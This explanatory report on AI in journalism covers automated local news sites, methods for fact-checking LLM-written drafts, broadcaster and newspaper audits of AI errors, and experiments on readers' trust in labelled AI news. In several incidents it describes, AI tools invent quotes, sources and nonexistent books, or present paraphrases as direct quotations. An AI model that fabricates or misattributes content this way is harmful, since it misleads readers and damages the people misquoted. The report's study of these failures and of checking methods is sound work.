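The automated site is still an improvement for a town with no reporter and no prospect of getting one. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, told Hutchins that a clearly labelled digest of public meetings could be useful there. He worries that people may think the digest meets the town's needs and become less willing to pay for the reporting that is still missing.

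Daily News is also recruiting in towns that already have newspapers. It has been looking for a founding editor in Aurora, Colorado, which has a community-owned weekly, and inviting people to "claim" its paper in Ouray, which has the Ouray County Plaindealer. Allen says he would rather work with existing newspapers, and that Daily News wouldn't compete with one that paid for its tools. Erin McIntyre, who co-owns the Plaindealer, rejects the idea because she doesn't want to associate her paper with what she calls "pseudo-news sites".

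A small paper can't afford to lose many readers. Suppose one takes in $6,000 a month from 600 subscribers paying $10 each, and spends $5,183 of it on a reporter. If 100 subscribers switch to a cheaper automated site, the paper's income falls to $5,000 and it can no longer pay the reporter. The town would then have some meeting summaries but no reported stories.

Larger publishers also have to decide what to do with the money AI saves. Quinn says he wants to give his reporters more time, not reduce their number, although the newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. Two months later its executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business, as Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. An unnamed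 person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI. But the company now plans to build AI agents into its daily work, and it is launching four websites about crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports. Its chief operating officer said the changes would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". One journalist who attended the meeting said it "wasn't about news", and staff heard little about local coverage.

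## How to check AI-written news for errors and assign responsibility

A newsroom that publishes AI-written drafts has to find their mistakes before readers do, and someone has to take responsibility for any it misses. Ordinary editing catches too few of these mistakes. A reporter who doesn't understand a budget often writes a vague sentence about it, which prompts the editor to ask questions. An LLM can write just as smoothly without the facts, so the editor has to check the draft against outside sources.

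### Checking one story

Suppose an LLM has turned the transcript of a council meeting into a report. A careful check has five steps:

1. Trace each claim to a line of the transcript or another document, and cut any claim that has no support.
2. Compare every quotation word for word with the recording or transcript, and confirm who said it.
3. Check names, job titles, dates and figures against a record that no AI produced, such as the council's own list of members.
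4. Look for omissions. List the main decisions and objections from the agenda and minutes before reading the draft, then see which ones it leaves out.
5. Record every error, including how it arose, who found it and whether readers saw it.

The first step takes longer than it sounds because one sentence can contain several claims. "The council approved the $400,000 contract after residents objected to the cost" contains at least four: that the council approved the contract, that it was worth $400,000, that residents objected beforehand, and that they objected to the cost. If they objected to a road closure instead, the sentence is wrong even though the vote and the figure are right.

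Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement. Listing what the story should include before reading the draft helps, because a fluent draft can make its selection of facts seem like the obvious one.

A system's error record shows how much to trust it. If 50 checked drafts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. After 300 clean drafts, the upper limit falls to about 1%. One error should also prompt a check of everything else produced in the same way. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, describes how the technology site CNET audited all 77 of its AI-written explainers in January 2023 after someone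 found errors in one, and corrected 41 of them. CNET used a much older system, but the lesson still holds. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive, noticed AI-generated quotes in two of his blog posts in late 2025 and didn't correct them. A journalist later found unverifiable quotes in 15 of his 53 posts.

### What the broadcasters' test found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants handle news. In 18 countries, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In 31% of answers, sources were missing, wrong or didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20%, and 14% lacked important context.

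The overall figure depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources. The other three assistants averaged about 34%. On accuracy alone, all four had significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

These results are out of date. The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash. Assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in six months, although the two rounds used somewhat different methods and product versions. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

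A newer but narrower test had better results. In August 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot spotted the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. But a chatbot that can reject a known falsehood may still get a death toll wrong on the first day of a disaster.

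Neither test measures how often an LLM makes mistakes when a newsroom gives it a transcript. The broadcasters' test is more useful for showing where errors occur. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. So a checker with limited time should start with figures that are still changing.

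Quotations also need care. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. In one, Perplexity changed a British union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". An editor who checked only that the quote kept her meaning would have missed the change, but searching the original article for the quote would have caught it. The EBU and BBC published a toolkit that sorts errors in AI answers into types, including unverifiable sources, wrongly attributed syndicated material and an overconfident tone. Newsrooms could use it as a checklist.

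### What a second AI can catch

A second AI can do some of the checking if it has the source material as well as the draft. It can detect figures that differ from the transcript, quotations that don't appear in it, and contradictions within the draft. In the broadcasters' test, for example, one Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

A second AI used to check the first is likely to miss errors that come from the source. If the transcript attributes a remark to the wrong councillor, neither AI will detect the error. Both may also rely on the same outdated information. The EBU and BBC found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him, so using one to check another would have falsely confirmed the answer.

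Adding AI checkers helps much less when they make the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain an error, and a second AI catches 80% of the errors it is able to notice. If it could notice all ten, two would remain. But if five of them come from a false document that both AIs have read, it catches only four of the other five, and six remain. A third AI that is just as good but has read the same document would leave about five. To catch those, the newsroom needs a person to call somebody who knows whether the document is true.

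The second AI can also invent support for a false claim. To guard against this, the newsroom can require the AI to quote the passage behind each claim, then use ordinary search software to confirm that the passage exists. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

### How often newspapers publish AI text, and how often it is wrong

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (October 2025) is the fullest audit of AI writing in American newspapers. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's commercial detector labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, which together make up the 9.1% given earlier. The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper sites but could use only those with working news feeds, so the sample may not represent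 the rest.

Small papers used AI more than large ones. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles from papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% from larger ones. The gap narrows to 8.5% against 5.0% when each newspaper counts equally. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019. Owners differed even more. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post, were below 1%. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, used AI mainly for routine material, and the detector flagged 81% of its weather reports.

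The share of articles flagged also varied by topic and language. The detector flagged 28% of weather articles but about 5% of those on crime and 4% of those on war. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation probably doesn't explain the language gap, since translating 300 English articles generally made the detector less likely to flag them.

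Readers could rarely have known whether AI was used, because only seven of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had none. Some of the 200 were mixed articles, in which AI may only have tidied the wording, and many editors wouldn't expect a label for that.

To compare accuracy, the researchers read 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quote, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The widely quoted figure of 8.2 times is 41 divided by 5. With samples this small, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 20. The ratio also doesn't cover the mixed articles, which made up 43% of everything the detector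 flagged.

The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because newspapers that use AI heavily may differ in other ways. An understaffed newspaper might both rely on AI and skip fact-checking. Suppose that half of all articles at understaffed newspapers contained an invented claim, compared with 2% at well-staffed ones, whether AI or a person wrote them. If 80% of the AI articles but 6% of the human-written ones came from understaffed newspapers, the error rates would be about 40% and 5%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

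For that explanation to be true, people at understaffed papers would have to invent something in half the articles they write, which is hard to believe. AI therefore probably accounts for a good part of the gap. A better test would have the same reporters write a randomly chosen set of stories with AI and the rest without, and have checkers look for errors without knowing which were which. The result would still apply only to the LLMs used. The 41% reflects tools available in summer 2025, and current ones may invent less.

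*Frontier models need only one text* comes closest to a follow-up. It includes 1,000 US news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, and a newer version of Pangram's detector labelled 188 of them AI. But the paper used these articles to compare detectors, not to measure how much AI text newspapers publish, so its figure doesn't show that the share has doubled since the earlier study. Nobody seems to have repeated the hand check for invented claims on 2026 articles.

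### What went wrong in known incidents

Press Gazette's list is useful for sorting incidents by cause. It can't show how common each cause is, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed and made public. The table gives an example of each main kind of mistake that Tobitt describes.

| Cause | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | Berlingske, Denmark, 2026 | A journalist used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotes from an older article but didn't include the article, and the tool made up the results |
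| Misquotation | Ars Technica, US, 2026 | A reporter pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and ended up publishing paraphrases as the blogger's own words |
| Fake author | Mississippi Free Press, US, 2026 | An editor became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match the byline |
| Unchecked supplied material | Port St Joe Star, US, reported in 2026 | A think tank that the paper trusted sent a column by a writer who turned out to be part of an Iranian influence operation |
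| Copied wording | New York Times, US, 2026 | A freelancer's AI tool inserted language from a Guardian book review |

The New York Times also published an AI-generated misquotation in April 2026. Its article about Canadian politics quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech, but he hadn't used the word. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Searching the speech for "turncoats" would have taken about a minute. The Times corrected the article more than two weeks later and said in a note that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), so even experienced journalists need to check quotations from AI tools.

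Science magazine's mistake was harder to catch. Someone impersonating Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist, sold the magazine an article apparently written with AI. The editors and the people quoted in the story communicated with the writer only by email. The editors learned the truth three months later from the real Williams's posts warning about the scam. Emailing the sources might have falsely reassured the editors, because the sources also thought they had dealt with Williams. The editors would probably have caught the scam by calling Williams on a number they found independently or by searching for the quotations, two of which had already appeared in other writers' stories.

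In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had used an AI agent to compile it for King Features, which syndicates material to many newspapers. The Sun-Times printed the supplement containing the list without having its own editors review it. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the problem, but the freelancer, the syndicator and the newspaper could each assume that somebody else had checked. The Sun-Times has since required outside material to meet its own editorial standards.

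Having a person review the draft isn't always enough. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool built by its owner, McClatchy, to produce a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, CJR reports. McClatchy says the reporters had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Every detail may have been in the reporters' notes, so a checker who asked only whether each detail was true might have approved the sentence. Checkers also have to confirm which witness each detail came from.

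### Who answers for an error

Readers can use a byline to assign responsibility only if the person named has seen the story. In September 2026 Cleveland.com published an article under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon and hadn't written or read it. Tobitt reports that the site then replaced her name with that of its "Express Desk", which uses AI and has staff review the results. The new byline is more accurate, but it doesn't identify a person. Naming both the reporter who gathered the facts and the editor who approved the AI draft would be clearer.

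Editors are responsible for deciding which stories may go out without review and who checks the rest, and they remain responsible after publication. The Sacramento Bee removed the disputed sentence without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's own policy. Readers of the first version would have had no way of knowing that it had changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes* argues that an independent press must be able to investigate and report its own mistakes, and that generative AI threatens this ability because so much about its use in journalism is still unknown. A newsroom that keeps its prompts, source files and drafts can at least work out where an error came from.

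If a false statement damages someone's reputation, libel law generally holds the publisher responsible, even if software wrote it. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was careless, while a politician has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. It is less clear how these tests apply when nobody at the outlet read the article before publication, and so nobody knew what it said. A claimant could argue that publishing accusations unread was itself reckless, especially if the outlet had records of frequent errors.

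Responsibility becomes harder to trace when an AI assistant retells a news story. Luis Jiménez of the EBU, quoted by Advanced Television, complains that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences. In one answer from the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was under way. A reader might blame the BBC for ChatGPT's error.

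European law gives publishers a reason to assign responsibility in advance. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required them to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) points out that the law doesn't ban newsrooms from using AI.

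A European newspaper whose editors check every draft can therefore publish AI text without a label. A site that publishes automatically, such as Italy's Redazione Zero, appears to need one, even though its publisher accepts responsibility for corrections. If a 44-second glance counted as a review, the exemption would cover almost anything, so a record of what the editor checked could become important evidence. Many readers would prefer a stricter rule. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news, though the sample was very small.

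Union agreements can cover matters that disclosure laws don't, such as who reviews AI drafts and whether they get enough time. McClatchy tells its journalists that its tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". According to CJR, the company's negotiator told the Sacramento Bee's union that the tool would leave reporters more time for original reporting. But the reporters now have to check the tool's versions for mistakes they would never have made. A useful agreement would count that checking as paid work, let reporters remove their names from versions they haven't approved, and specify who must publish a correction.

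### Rules for disclosing AI use

Newspapers disagree most openly about outside contributors, because editors often don't see how they work. In the summer of 2025, Pangram's detector flagged 4.6% of opinion articles at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal for AI use, compared with 0.7% of their news articles, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives. Veteran columnists hardly ever used AI.

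Two cases in August 2026 show how much newspapers' rules on AI differ. The Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten a column before sending it to the Financial Times. The paper kept the column online but added a note that its code prohibits using AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write an opinion article for the Wall Street Journal. The Journal had published it without a disclosure and saw no need to add one. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said that what matters is whether an article reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

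*Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal editor's stated position as permission for opinion writers to use AI without telling readers. The Journal has published no AI guidelines for contributors. The Canadian magazine Policy Options, by contrast, said it would reject articles whose authors fail to disclose their use of AI, after discovering that it had published an apparently fake writer.

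The Journal's position is reasonable for the opinion itself. Readers of Druckenmiller's article mainly wanted to know what he thought of the US Treasury's bond policy, and they could learn that from an article under his name. His byline protects them less from factual errors, because an author can sincerely believe a statistic that an LLM invented. If authors disclosed their use of an LLM, the editor would at least know to check such claims more closely, even if the paper never told readers.

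Public disclosures of AI use vary in detail. One article about the broadcasters' test, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, ends with a note that an AI assistant drafted it and a human then edited it. This note is clearer than "produced with AI assistance", but readers still can't tell from it whether the editor checked the figures against the original report.

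Rules that rely on contributors to disclose AI use will miss some of it. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that writers lean towards not disclosing it, contrary to what readers expect. AI detectors are also unreliable on edited text. Editors can instead ask every contributor, whether or not they disclose AI use, for a source for each factual claim and a recording or document for each quotation.

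## How to find out whether readers will accept AI-written news

A newsroom can check every AI-written draft and still fail if people won't read or pay for the articles. Studies of readers' reactions often seem to contradict one another, mainly because researchers mix up four questions that need different tests.

| Question | Suitable test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can readers tell? | Show people human and AI texts, ask which is which, and compare their scores with guessing | Whether they mind |
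| Do they rate the text lower? | Give each person a human or AI text at random, without mentioning AI, and ask for a rating | What they would think if they knew |
| Does a label lower their trust? | Give everyone the same text, with an AI label for a random half | Whether lower trust changes what they do |
| Do they read or pay less? | Give a random half of an outlet's readers the AI version, and record visits and renewals | Why they stay or leave |

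Suppose one group reads a journalist's article and rates it 3.4 out of 5, while another reads an AI-written article with an AI label and rates it 3.2. The lower score could come from the writing or from the label. To find out which, researchers need four groups, so that some people see each article with the label and some without it. If both articles score 3.4 without the label and 3.2 with it, the label lowered the score and the writing made no difference.

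### Judging the text without knowing who wrote it

People who follow journalism can tell AI-written news from human-written news slightly more often than not. CJR asked its readers to distinguish the opening sentences of five real news stories from ones written by ChatGPT. The average score from nearly 1,500 responses was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and fewer than one person in ten got all five right. ChatGPT got four right on the same test. People who take a quiz on a journalism site probably know more about news writing than most, so the general public might do worse.

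Readers may find AI text duller or less convincing even when they can't tell it from human writing, so researchers also ask for ratings. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, tested this with 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland in May 2024. They took ten articles on Swiss politics from the public broadcaster SRF and made two more versions of each. For the first, ChatGPT rewrote the whole article without leaving anything out. For the second, they gave it only the headline and introduction, and it wrote the rest.

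Each participant read two 150-word excerpts of one kind and rated them without knowing how they had been written. The average credibility ratings were almost identical on a five-point scale, at 3.39 for the journalists' articles, 3.37 for the rewritten ones and 3.38 for those ChatGPT wrote from the headline and introduction. Ratings for expertise and readability were also similar. The researchers had planned for a sample that could detect moderate differences, so they might have missed small ones.

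This is good evidence that readers accept the prose, but it is also a little alarming. ChatGPT had to supply any further facts in the third version without access to the reporting, and readers found the result just as credible. Without checking the facts, readers could only judge whether the excerpts sounded like reliable news, so a newsroom can't use their ratings to test accuracy.

In *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Tures describes a larger, less formal comparison, a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in the New York Times on 9 March 2026. An AI had picked existing pieces of strong writing and written its own version of each. Readers chose the passage they preferred, and they picked the AI's version 54% of the time.

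The passages were literary and scientific writing, not news reports, so nobody had to decide whether to rely on them. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), whose writer preferred the human passage in three of the five pairs, objects that the AI, Claude, chose the human samples and that not all of them are especially good. Anyone who reads modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them, which would make that comparison not fully blind. An average over five pairs can also hide large differences between them. If AI won 90% of the choices in one pair and 45% in each of the other four, it would average 54%, even though most people preferred the human passage in four of the five pairs.

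### What a label does

Once readers of the Swiss articles learned how ChatGPT had been involved, they were more willing to continue reading than people who had read the journalists' versions, perhaps out of curiosity. But they were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future. A publisher that announced its first AI-written article might therefore see only a brief rise in interest.

Most experiments have found that AI labels reduce trust. Luca Cian and three colleagues ran two in 2022, before most people had used an LLM, with more than 4,000 participants in total. Cian reports in an article for UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, that labelling a story "AI-generated" made people trust it 7 to 14 percentage points less, whether it was true or false. Such a label makes readers more suspicious without making them better at spotting falsehoods. For example, if people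 believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and a label lowers both figures by ten points, the gap is still 30 points.

Readers can trust AI-written news less without doubting its facts. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed Americans real articles produced by HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up that sells automated news. Participants considered the articles less trustworthy when they carried an AI label, but no less accurate or fair. The effect appeared mostly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about how journalists work. This is a problem for newspapers that depend on subscriptions, because these people are probably the most likely to subscribe.

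Listing the sources behind each article largely cancelled the effect. An editor who already asks for a source for every claim could publish that list with little extra work. But the list might reassure readers even if none of them opened a source, so somebody at the newspaper would still have to check that the sources support the article.

The most representative estimate comes from Britain, where Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt drew their sample at random from postal addresses instead of relying on internet volunteers. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), they showed 3,861 people an article about universal basic income in mid-2024, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of the participants, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

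The label had a real but small effect, lowering the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. That is as if one reader in six rated it a point lower and the rest ignored the label. People who saw the label were also less interested in learning about the policy, but their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation didn't change.

The label's effect on trust may also shrink as people get used to AI. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, a random half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news before they read the article. The label lowered accuracy ratings less in this group. At the time, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology. Cian thinks the loss of trust is not fading, and cites the University of Arizona experiments described earlier, in which people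 who disclosed their AI use were trusted less. The British experiment is better evidence about familiarity because it assigned the explanation at random. But it compared people on a single day, so it can't show how the same readers would react after years of seeing labels.

Newsrooms also have to decide how much a label should explain. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read ChatGPT's short versions of real news stories, attributed to a fictional outlet. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a single line, and some had a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that a person had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the paragraph lowered trust and made participants less likely to say they would subscribe. Participants were more likely to spend a token to see the original source with either disclosure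 than with none, and they did so most often with the paragraph.

About two-thirds of the participants nevertheless said they preferred the detailed version. Many of those who preferred a single line wanted to be able to open a longer explanation. A publisher that offered this would probably satisfy most of them without making everyone read the details.

The study split only 40 people into two groups, so one person changing their mind about subscribing shifts a group's result by about five percentage points. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Wang and colleagues found, so it isn't good evidence that one-line labels are harmless. The longer notices also described more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the one-line label mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the longer notice listed AI help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have disliked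 the amount of AI involved rather than the amount of detail.

### What readers do when they suspect AI

Participants give up nothing when they rate an article, so ratings are a weak guide to what people will do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, and then offered them its weekly newsletter. The article came with either a news agency's photograph of a protest in California or a closely matched AI-generated image. Some people in each group also saw a line giving the image's source.

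Neither the AI image nor the label made a clear difference to sign-ups. With the real photograph and no credit, 36.5% of people asked for the newsletter, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other three groups. Participants were also bad at telling the AI image from the real photograph. Without a credit or label, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image.

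People's beliefs about the image were a better guide to whether they signed up. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduces demand and that readers punish outlets they suspect of using AI.

That may be right, but the experiment assigned images and labels at random, not readers' beliefs about them. Someone who already distrusts the media may be more likely both to suspect a photograph and to refuse a newsletter. The researchers also asked about the image after offering the newsletter, so some people who had turned it down may have looked for a reason to justify their refusal. The experiment shows that one AI image, labelled or not, did little harm to sign-ups, but not what would happen if readers came to think of a whole outlet as AI-written.

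### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The best evidence about paying readers comes from an experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung, the largest German newspaper that isn't a tabloid. The experiment was about AI fakes in general, not AI-written articles in the paper, so it is better evidence of whether a trusted newspaper can benefit from readers' worries about AI than of whether those readers would accept AI-written news.

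For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the newspaper to invite people to take a quiz in February and March 2025. Subscribers got an email, and 1% of website visitors saw a pop-up. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 94% were subscribers. The researchers had publicly registered the trial as *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* before the first invitations went out.

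The software gave each person one of two quizzes at random. In the AI quiz, people looked at three pairs of pictures and said whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. They got 28% of the answers right, barely better than the 25% they could expect from guessing. In the comparison quiz, people looked at similar pictures and said which countries they showed, and got 88% right. Because both groups took a quiz on the newspaper's site, the researchers could separate the effect of learning about AI fakes from the effect of taking part.

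The AI quiz, which had three questions about pictures, raised people's worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, a moderate effect for such a short quiz. It also lowered their average trust in six outlets and platforms, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, by 0.05 standard deviations. (The 2025 version of the paper by Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1.) Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself fell by 0.019 points on a scale with a top score of 3, equivalent to about one reader in 50 rating the newspaper a point lower.

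Those readers then used the newspaper more. The researchers could match about 6,000 participants with their browsing and subscription records. In the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more daily visits than the comparison group, or about one extra visit for every three people over that period. The increase in visits faded within three weeks. After five months, the share who were still subscribers was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

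If the researchers had asked people only how they felt, they would have concluded that the quiz hurt the newspaper. Asking people how much they would pay wouldn't have helped either, because the two groups' answers barely differed.

#### Why trust could fall while use rose

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet is somewhat unreliable. Call an outlet's usual level of error σ. AI fakes add an amount Δ to the errors of an ordinary outlet, while a trustworthy one can catch some of them and so adds only a fraction, α:

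ordinary outlet's error = σ + Δ

trustworthy outlet's error = σ + αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1

Suppose σ is 1 for a careful newspaper and 3 for a social media feed, Δ is 2, and the newspaper catches three-quarters of the fakes, so its α is 0.25. The newspaper's error rises from 1 to 1.5 and the feed's from 3 to 5. Readers are right to trust both less, but they now have more reason to choose the newspaper, because the gap between their errors has grown from 2 to 3.5.

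The model applies only to outlets that are good enough at catching fakes. If the newspaper caught none, its error would rise to 3 and it would have no advantage over the feed. In an extended version, outlets can pay to improve their checking, and the more trustworthy ones can charge higher prices. A newspaper that used AI to write more articles while checking them less would give up what makes it more valuable in this model.

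#### How far to trust the result

The increase in retention is promising, but the estimate is imprecise. About 3,080 people took each quiz in that comparison, so a difference of 1.1 percentage points is only about 35 subscribers. With the margin of error, the true effect could be from about 0.3 to 2.1 points.

It is also unclear why the gap in subscriptions grew after the extra visits had stopped, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five. In a follow-up survey of a smaller, different sample in February 2026, the two groups no longer differed measurably in their trust or their worry about misinformation. The quiz may have given people a lasting reason to stay subscribed, one the survey didn't measure, or chance may have enlarged the later gap.

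The AI quiz was also much harder than the comparison quiz, and a hard quiz may be more memorable or more fun. Campante and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the results held when they left out people who had taken other surveys on the site. They also found that, within the comparison group, people who found the geography questions hard behaved much like those who found them easy. A better check would be to give the comparison group a geography quiz as hard as the AI one.

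The participants had chosen to take a quiz from Süddeutsche Zeitung, a newspaper that most of them already paid for and that is known for major investigations such as the Panama Papers. The extra visits came from its heaviest readers, while the lightest readers didn't change their habits. The result may therefore not apply to people who rarely read news, or to a paper that few people trust. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper, which has a commercial interest in the result.

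The researchers estimate that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year. The newspaper had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024, and 1.1% of them is about 3,100 people, so the estimate comes to roughly €145 a year for each one who stays. The estimate seems to assume, optimistically, that subscribers who ignored the invitation would have reacted like those who accepted it.

A second trial could resolve some of these doubts. The same team planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups in September 2025, according to the trial's registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). One group would get an email with an article and quiz on spotting AI-generated videos, the second a link to a different article, and the third no email. By April 2026 the registry listed the trial as completed but gave no results, and the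 team's July 2026 presentation covers only the first experiment.

Even a trial of that size may miss a real effect. With 50,000 people in each group and similar cancellation rates, the margin of error for retention would be about 0.2 percentage points. If one subscriber in ten took the quiz and it raised their retention by 1.1 points, the average for the whole group would rise by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

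### What people say about AI and news

Surveys find much stronger resistance to AI-made news than most of the experiments do. In June and July 2025, Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). LaPierre (2025), in *AI and news*, gives the shares who said they were comfortable with each way of producing news:

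| How the news is produced | Share comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely by people | 62% |
| Mostly by people, with help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

More than a third of people weren't comfortable even with news made entirely by humans, so some of the discomfort in the last row of the table is distrust of news in general. But comfort falls by 50 percentage points between the first row and the last. Most people accepted AI for spelling, grammar and translation, but far fewer wanted it to create an artificial presenter. According to the Reuters Institute, people expect news to become cheaper and faster, but less transparent and trustworthy, if AI plays a larger role.

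Only 33% of respondents thought journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it, MediaPost reports. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who distrust it. People who distrust the news are therefore the least likely to believe a promise of human review.

LaPierre expects people to trust AI tools more as they use them more, which could reduce journalists' advantage. The survey partly supports this, since regular users do trust the tools more. But between 2024 and 2025, comfort with news made mostly or entirely by AI fell slightly, even though the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34%. People may like using AI for other tasks, such as planning a holiday, without wanting it to report the news.

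A growing minority of people get news from chatbots. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 10% of people across 45 markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure was 17% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest group. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. The most common use, at 42%, was asking follow-up questions.

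In the same report, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of those who didn't use them for news. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who trust them are more willing to use them. It also doesn't show that chatbot users would accept a newspaper without reporters, since much of what a chatbot tells them comes from reporters' work.

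Among everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news, 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. If all of that 4% were among the 10% who use chatbots for news weekly, four in ten weekly users would be clicking through regularly. The survey therefore doesn't show that hardly any chatbot users click through, although publishers may still lose many visits because of AI summaries.

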